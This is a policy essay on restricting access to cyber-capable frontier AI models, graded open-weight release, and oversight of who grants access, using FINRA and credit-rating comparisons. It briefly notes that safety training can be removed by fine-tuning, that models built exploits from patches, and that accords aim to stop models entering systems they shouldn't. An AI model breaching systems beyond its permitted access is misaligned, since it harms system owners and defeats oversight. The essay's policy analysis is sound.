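If a plant starts with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships out 60 and has 187 left, then 3 kilograms are missing. The agency assumes that a country could need as little as 8 kilograms for a first bomb, so inspectors have to find out whether the 3 kilograms are a measurement error. The method is weakest at the largest plants. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

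The nuclear non-proliferation system has failed before, even though nuclear materials are easy to track. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors checked the sites it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Copying a model's parameters leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Unlike reactor fuel, the copy is never used up. A country that supplies reactor fuel can stop deliveries, and a developer can cut off remote access to a model, but neither the developer nor its government can take back parameters that have been downloaded.

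Large data centres partly restore the conditions for inspection. A training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would need about 87,000 chips to finish in 100 days, if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 120 megawatts, as much as a small city. Inspectors could find the building from satellite images and electricity records, then count the chips. But running a finished model the size of GLM-5.3 takes roughly one server with eight chips, which could be hidden in a cupboard.

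Inspections could therefore help police the training of new frontier models but not the use of copied ones. They would also get harder every year. If better algorithms halved the computing needed every nine months, a training run that took 87,000 chips would take about 22,000 after 18 months and 5,400 after three years. Inspectors would need to see records of the work too, because a chip count wouldn't show whether a building was training a translation model or one that attacks power grids.

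A country that gives up developing its own frontier models would also want assurance that it could keep using other countries' models. The events of 2026 gave America's allies little reason to expect continued access.

### What exclusion did to allies

In September, the White House ordered American AI companies to stop sharing their newest models with British safety officials, so AISI missed the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. The administration reversed the order in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

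The exclusion was short, but it affected a close ally with unusual expertise. It also showed that a country can lose the ability to track new capabilities even while its hospitals and banks keep using the products. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards.

Countries had already begun planning to reduce their dependence. After the June shutdown, RUSI described a European Commission package that would support open-source AI tools and more European computing capacity. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Other projects include Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. Some countries are starting from Chinese models instead of training their own from scratch. For example,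 Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

None of this will soon give a country its own model comparable to Mythos. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU, and found no developer there that had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates put both France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below that level. These governments also have little legal power over the companies that do train such models. Outside the EU, none of the twenty requires developers to evaluate their models.

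Schwab and colleagues also discuss Anton Leicht's argument that the push for sovereignty is a reflex that leaves these countries on a "permanent periphery". He thinks they can achieve more by governing how AI models are deployed. He is probably right about the race for the best model, since a country that spent heavily to be a year behind would still depend on others for the newest defences. But a country that only wants a fallback could download a good open-weight model now, pay for the computers to run it and train security teams to use it. This would cost much less than training a frontier model, though the country would have to check the model for hidden faults and could not count on Chinese companies to publish the next one.

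### Whether a few months are worth having

Restricting access has drawbacks beyond annoying allies. RUSI argues that it pushes other countries towards Chinese open-weight models, which gives China influence and takes customers away from American companies. Those customers' money and their engineers' experience then help improve the Chinese models that American policy was trying to stay ahead of. This seems plausible over several years. But AISI says the lag on cyber tasks has "broadly held" since July, so there is no sign yet that the June restrictions sped up China's developers.

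In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, questions whether the delay achieved much. He had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, citing as evidence that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month with little visible harm. A run of serious flaws, which some called "Black October", was then disclosed in widely used software, including the code-hosting service GitLab. Lambert mostly stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" understates the turbulence for people who weren't expecting any.

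The original argument does not account for the four months defenders spent using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. If little happened in September, the danger may always have been modest, or the head start may have worked. October's disclosures don't settle which explanation is right, since defenders find flaws too.

Fasano and colleagues argue for delay by citing the more than 10,000 flaws that defenders found before comparable models spread. But when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November, Anthropic still knew of fixes for only a small share of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects.

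How much a delay helps depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose 1,000 dangerous flaws exist and defenders fix 40 a month. After a six-month delay, attackers with a new model would find 760 still open. Doubling either the delay or the repair rate would cut that to 520. Governments can't reliably slow foreign developers, but they can pay for more people to review and release fixes.

Users need time to install those fixes as well. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users, and the model worked backwards from them to build attacks on six versions of the browser. Bogaart and colleagues put the cost at about $1,000 per version. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. Even so, once such models are public, software makers have much less time to get a fix onto everyone's computer.

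A few months' delay is therefore useful for a capability as new as Mythos Preview's was in April, provided defenders use the time to fix their systems. Once an open-weight model can do the same thing, the delay is worth little and the harm to allies is still growing, so the restriction should probably loosen. For example, on AISI's tests, Mythos 5 has nearly lost its advantage over models a criminal can download, so denying it to a vetted European hospital would now protect very little.

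### The exemption and graded release

The American review framework covers only closed models. Presidential advisers told companies on 4 August that the government would not, for now, start similar voluntary testing for open-weight models, according to a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The administration gave no public reason.

Several reasons are likely. Officials wanted the United States to lead in open models, and a review that slowed American models would leave more of the field to Chinese ones. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had also campaigned against early restrictions on models themselves, arguing that open models strengthen defence and competition and that restrictions would leave a few closed companies with a monopoly. Nvidia has an interest here, since it sells chips to those who run these models, but the worry about monopoly is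 reasonable in a market this concentrated. The framework also suits open models poorly, because early access for trusted partners matters less when anyone can get the model a month later.

None of these reasons shows that open-weight models are safer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that, for each model, a developer publish the parameters only if it has credible evidence that it can manage the risks, and otherwise offer limited access. They warn that licence terms are not enough to manage those risks, citing reports that Chinese military researchers used a Meta model despite terms forbidding it. Safety training isn't enough either, because a user can undo it cheaply by training the model further, sometimes without meaning to.

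Two Chinese companies have tried something like graded release. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners for two weeks before publishing the parameters. Serious open-source flaws found by Mythos Preview took about that long to patch on average, so users had almost no time to install the patches. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot also said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the parameters. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges without further modification. Either the reduction was too small or it targeted a narrower skill than the ranges test.

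A more careful version might have three stages. The developer would first run the model only on its own servers, where it could watch for misuse. Next, a few vetted laboratories would receive the parameters on secure computers and test how easily someone could remove the safeguards. The developer would publish the parameters only after software makers had had some months to fix the flaws the model could find. Defenders would still get the benefits that AISI lists for open-weight models, including private hosting and a model that no supplier can change or withdraw, which a hospital that lost Fable 5 in June would value.

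Graded release is vulnerable to leaks and competitors. One copy stolen during the second stage would end the process, and a six-month wait would not benefit the public if a rival published an equal model in the second month. Waiting would also prolong the advantage of closed companies and the organisations they approve. The case for graded release is therefore strongest for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of danger. A developer whose model adds nothing to what people can already download has little reason to wait. The United States could apply that test to American developers on its own, but it would need China's agreement to cover the companies that published the strongest open-weight cyber models of 2026.

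## Checks on the companies and officials who grant access

As long as a model stays on its developer's servers, somebody has to decide who may use its restricted abilities. Whoever decides has power over other organisations, even without running the model. If two small firms compete to test hospitals' security and the developer lets only one use its model to write exploits, the other will find fewer flaws and lose contracts. The refused firm has a reason to please the people who could approve it next year, perhaps by buying their other products or keeping its criticism private. Nobody has to ask for these favours, because a firm refused without reasons will guess at what might help.

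Many companies are already in this position. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the US government's "trusted partner" programme as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

### A developer's customers, investors and rivals

The organisations a developer admits are also its customers, which creates a conflict of interest. A bank that would spend $2 million a year is worth more to the developer than a charity that would spend $2,000, even if the charity's software protects more people. Investors create a similar conflict. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, and both were early members of Project Glasswing. Their inclusion is weak evidence of favouritism, because much of the world's software depends on them and any sensible list would have included them. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had passed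 over a comparable company that owned no stake, but outsiders don't know which companies it considered and left out.

In June 2025, after reports that its rival OpenAI planned to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Businesses often refuse to supply a competitor, and programmers who lost Claude in Windsurf could use it elsewhere. But cutting off a rival's access to a model like Mythos could leave the rival's customers easier to attack.

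Anthropic and OpenAI both sell tools that look for flaws in code, so a security firm that applies for access to one of their restricted tiers may need that access to compete with the company deciding whether to grant it. Nobody has reported that either company refused a security firm access for competitive reasons.

### Favouritism by governments

The clearest documented case of official pressure began as a contract dispute. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on how the military could use Claude in classified work. According to RUSI, they disagreed about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) noted that this designation is usually reserved for foreign adversaries.

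About two months later, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials probably would not have wanted newer models from the company if they had really thought its products endangered the government, so the label looks more like leverage. It restricted what the government could buy and did not control who could use Mythos, but RUSI argues that a company in that position can hardly refuse the government's next "voluntary" request.

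It is harder to say whether the June export controls were also a punishment. The Associated Press reported that some of President Trump's allies blamed Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the need for more scrutiny. But officials also held back OpenAI's model two weeks later, and OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with them.

CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported on 17 July that the administration now dictated which organisations got frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Constantin's summary in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval through the Gold Eagle programme. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

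That reply doesn't contradict the report, since a company can join a scheme freely and then find that officials choose its customers. Joint selection was already official policy, because the June executive order provided for developers to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", as quoted in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. Officials did approve the first customers for GPT-5.6 and the organisations that got Mythos 5 back in June, but two anonymous sources are weak evidence that they made the final decision on every customer.

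It is not known whether officials have used this power to reward friends. Policy analysts told The Register they feared this, but no company has shown that it lost access for political reasons. That would be difficult to show because the list of trusted partners is secret, as Fortune reported. Friends of the administration can evidently lose access too, and lobbying can restore it. Britain's AI Security Institute lost early access to new models in September and got it back after a British minister lobbied for it.

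Officials might also keep the best capability for themselves. The NSA, which decides which models the order covers, both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it can gain from a flaw that nobody repairs. It once kept a serious Windows flaw secret for years. Its tool for exploiting the flaw was stolen and then published in 2017, and a month later criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. There is no public evidence that any agency has delayed defenders' access to an AI model to preserve this kind of advantage. In April the main civilian cyber agency was itself still waiting for access to Mythos Preview.

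Government ownership of AI companies could create another conflict of interest. RUSI notes that Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in these companies, after the government acquired 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A government that owned part of one developer would profit by delaying another's release.

### How brokers regulate themselves

Most of the 2026 proposals for an outside check copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Thomas (2026) explains how FINRA works.

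A brokerage must join FINRA before it can trade, so more than 3,000 competing firms follow the same rules. Their fees pay for FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's. FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC must approve major changes, which go out for public comment first and often take a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC also requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

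If a FINRA examiner finds that a broker has been trading in a customer's account without permission, FINRA can fine the broker, order repayment, or suspend or permanently bar the broker from the business. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the case, because the Constitution probably doesn't let a private body put a company out of business on its own authority.

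Self-regulation has failed badly at times. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, and in 1994 two economists noticed that for many large stocks the dealers almost never used the odd eighths. Investors who bought and later sold these stocks therefore lost at least 25 cents a share to the gap between buying and selling prices, when they could have lost 12.5. FINRA's predecessor had let this go on, and the SEC made it put more outsiders on its board.

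An older case more closely resembles a refusal of AI access. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to disconnect their direct lines to the small Texas brokerages of Harold Silver. He repeatedly asked why and got no explanation. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's power to regulate its members did not shield it from antitrust law when it cut someone off without notice, reasons or a hearing. Under current law, anyone an exchange shuts out of its services can appeal to the SEC, but a hospital that an AI developer turns down has no comparable right.

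### The proposals for AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known version in July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a federally overseen standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would test models that exceeded certain benchmark scores, up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily until the tests had proved reliable. After that, they could release a model in the United States only if it passed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

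Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. According to unnamed sources in Claims Journal's reprint of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Wall Street and Silicon Valley would set safety standards together. Banks know what an attack on them would involve, but they also want early access to the models, so they would be helping to write rules for their own suppliers.

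Thomas's April proposal is closest to FINRA. Congress would create a new agency and require every developer above certain limits to join a self-regulatory body built from the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the FINRA model as reasonable but want to separate its functions. The work of defining "safe" would have neutral funding, developers would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a public-interest record would run the tests.

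| | Membership | Funding | Control of the rules | Penalties | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Compulsory | Industry fees | SEC approves them | Fines, suspensions, bars | FINRA, then SEC, then courts |
| Thomas | Compulsory above set limits | Industry fees | New agency has the final say | Fines, suspension of a model, bars | Agency has the final say |
| Hassabis | Voluntary, later a condition of US release | Mostly industry | Standards body under federal oversight | No US release, once compulsory | Not specified |
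| Bessent, as reported | Unknown | Unknown | Reports to the SEC, whose role is unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Agreements that guarantee access to models | Neutral for standards, industry for tools | Separate from industry and testers | Not specified | Not specified |

Thomas has the most complete answer, but it gives every member company a seat on the board. FINRA has thousands of members, while this body might have a dozen, so each company would help write the rules for its closest rivals. Thomas would add independent directors and argues that burdensome rules could hardly keep newcomers out of a business where a model already costs billions. That is true for a company trying to build the world's best model, but less so for one trying to match last year's best, which costs far less every year.

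All these plans address whether a model is safe to release, but none provides a check on how a developer chooses customers for a restricted model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favour bodies that could limit access to systems they judge too dangerous, but that would add another gatekeeper. A standards body could certify that Mythos 5.2 is safe for vetted hospitals without examining why one hospital got it and another didn't. The right of appeal that Congress gave people in Silver's position would be a suitable check, and it could be added to any of the plans.

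The government has adopted none of them so far. A draft executive order on federal oversight failed to win enough support inside the administration, and by late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body, according to The Next Web's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027. It would have industry members, as FINRA does, but no government overseer like the SEC, which corrected the Nasdaq dealers.

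On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that the president called "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. In December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). The controls are meant to stop models from behaving in unexpected ways, such as getting into computer systems they shouldn't, and none of the published commitments covers how the companies choose their customers.

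Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that self-regulatory bodies can only ever be part of AI regulation, and warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors. The September plan is the version most open to that objection because it has no public supervisor.

### When the assessed company pays

Before 2008, a bank selling mortgage-backed securities needed a high credit rating because many investors could buy only the safest grade. The bank paid for the rating, and it could show the same securities to several agencies, hear roughly what rating each would give, and hire the more generous ones.

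This distorts the results even if every analyst is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 30 percent chance of mistakenly giving a weak security the top grade, and their mistakes are independent. If the bank has to use whichever agency a regulator assigns, it gets an undeserved top grade 30 percent of the time. If it can consult all three and needs only one to say yes, the chance is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 percent

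A rating agency that keeps losing business to a more lenient rival also has a reason to relax its own standards. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Payment doesn't explain all of those downgrades, since the agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide.

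The six companies in the accord will each hire their own auditor, so they could shop around in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues use the rating agencies to argue that no AI company's money should influence the standards, but they don't say who would pay instead. Their remedy may also be stricter than necessary. The rating agencies' problem had less to do with who paid them than with the seller's freedom to choose the agency. FINRA's members pay for FINRA, but they can't take their fees to a more lenient regulator. A compulsory levy on developers, with a public body assigning the auditors, would remove most of the temptation without needing annual funding from Congress. The Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings in 2010, but the final law only ordered the SEC to study the idea.

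A levy wouldn't help if a developer could punish a critical auditor by cutting off its access to models. Nguyen and colleagues sensibly propose putting several years' funding and guaranteed access to models, including unreleased ones, into the same agreement, so that a developer can't quietly withdraw either.

### Powers that anyone can look up

The AI Act sets out the powers of the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. RUSI explains that, under Articles 91 and 92, the office can demand information and documents from a developer, test a model and appoint independent experts to test it. Each demand must state its legal basis, purpose and a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

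In the American process, the threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether officials treated two developers alike. RUSI calls this contrast "arguably the heart of the matter". It accepts that governments may have good reasons to examine models, but objects to criteria that outsiders cannot see.

The published powers also have weaknesses. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside testers without defining it. The American review has the advantage of happening before release, when it can do the most good. The AI Office also can't make an American developer serve a hospital in Lyon. Its powers are a good model for how a government should request disclosure, but they don't establish how to choose between applicants for access.

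### A minimum procedure

Suppose the company whose software runs the accounts of 200 African banks applies for access to a restricted cyber model, and the developer refuses. What would the company need in order to find out whether the refusal was fair?

An applicant would need to have known the criteria beforehand. Anthropic already publishes many of its own, including the grounds for refusal. The government should also publish the criteria it uses to approve or remove names. The criteria should include an order of priority for when places are short, because security requirements alone can't settle the choice between two applicants who both meet them.

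Next, a rejected applicant needs written reasons, including which criterion it failed and who made the decision. If the July reports were right, the White House may have made a decision that the applicant attributes to Anthropic, and the applicant could spend months improving its security when the objection was to its country.

The people who review applications for access should have nothing to gain from the outcome. A developer can keep its sales staff out of the decision, hide the size of the expected contract from its reviewers, and send applications from competitors and investors to an outside reviewer. Officials who approve recipients should own no shares in AI developers and record any contact with applicants' lobbyists. If the government buys a stake in a developer, approval decisions should move to a body that doesn't answer to the department holding the shares.

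An appeal should go to someone who had no part in the first decision and should have a short deadline, perhaps ten working days for a security tool. When attackers are rare, most rejected applicants are honest, so a second review will often be worthwhile. Developers could already offer independent arbitration by contract, but an appeal against an official's decision would need a new law or at least a new executive order.

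Finally, an auditor should regularly check who got in. A list of approved organisations isn't enough for this. Suppose 400 organisations apply, 80 of which are connected to the developer as investors or large customers. The developer approves 75 percent of the connected applicants and 45 percent of the others, which looks damning. The auditor then sorts the applications by the quality of the applicants' security:

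| | Connected applicants approved | Other applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Strong security | 54 of 60 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Weak security | 6 of 20 (30%) | 72 of 240 (30%) |
| All | 60 of 80 (75%) | 144 of 320 (45%) |

Among applicants with equally good security, connections made no difference. The auditor could discover this only by reading the rejected applications as well as the successful ones. In another year, the auditor might find favouritism in such files even though the totals looked fair. The auditor should also check how the developer scored security, because a biased reviewer could give friends higher scores than they deserved.

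If these duties covered ordinary chatbots, a developer could reasonably object that a private company may choose its customers. Access to a restricted cyber model is more like the exchange's lines to Silver's brokerages, because applicants have few alternatives and refusal can do them serious harm. The duties could therefore apply only to restricted tiers and lapse once applicants can get a comparable model elsewhere.

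### What can stay secret

Some of this information would help attackers. Publishing the exact signs that reviewers look for would help impostors avoid them, and publishing test questions would let developers train models to pass. Thieves could use a full list of approved users to choose which accounts to steal. Nguyen and colleagues add that FINRA's examinations have never produced national security secrets, whereas tests of frontier models soon will. A body with early access to every laboratory's models would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

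Their solution for test results has three levels: public ratings, findings that only the laboratory sees, and classified details. Decisions about access could work similarly. The public would see the criteria, the numbers of approvals and refusals, and how long decisions took. An applicant would see the reasons in its own case. The auditor and the appeal body would have security clearances and see everything. They would already have much of the information they need, since the government's unpublished framework requires detailed logs of who uses the models during review, according to Axios.

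The case for secrecy doesn't extend to the criteria for granting access. An impostor who reads Anthropic's guide learns which credentials a testing firm needs, but still has to get them. The US government has likewise published, since 2017, the rules agencies use to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it for their own use, but keeps most individual decisions secret. In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, as Stan (2026) reported in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. They argued that secrecy helps the large companies that have already seen it. That harm is happening now, and officials haven't explained what danger publication would create.

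Classified evidence makes it harder to give reasons, but a court has dealt with this before. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farms near a naval training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but could withhold the classified evidence. Ralls already owned property, so a new applicant for access to an AI model would have a weaker claim under that ruling. A customer about to lose access it had paid for might have a stronger claim than a new applicant.

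Sometimes even a general reason would reveal too much. For instance, a foreign intelligence service could learn from it that reviewers had recognised its front company. The developer could then give no reason and send the file straight to the appeal body. The auditor should publish how often this happens, because a developer or official could use the exception to hide favouritism.
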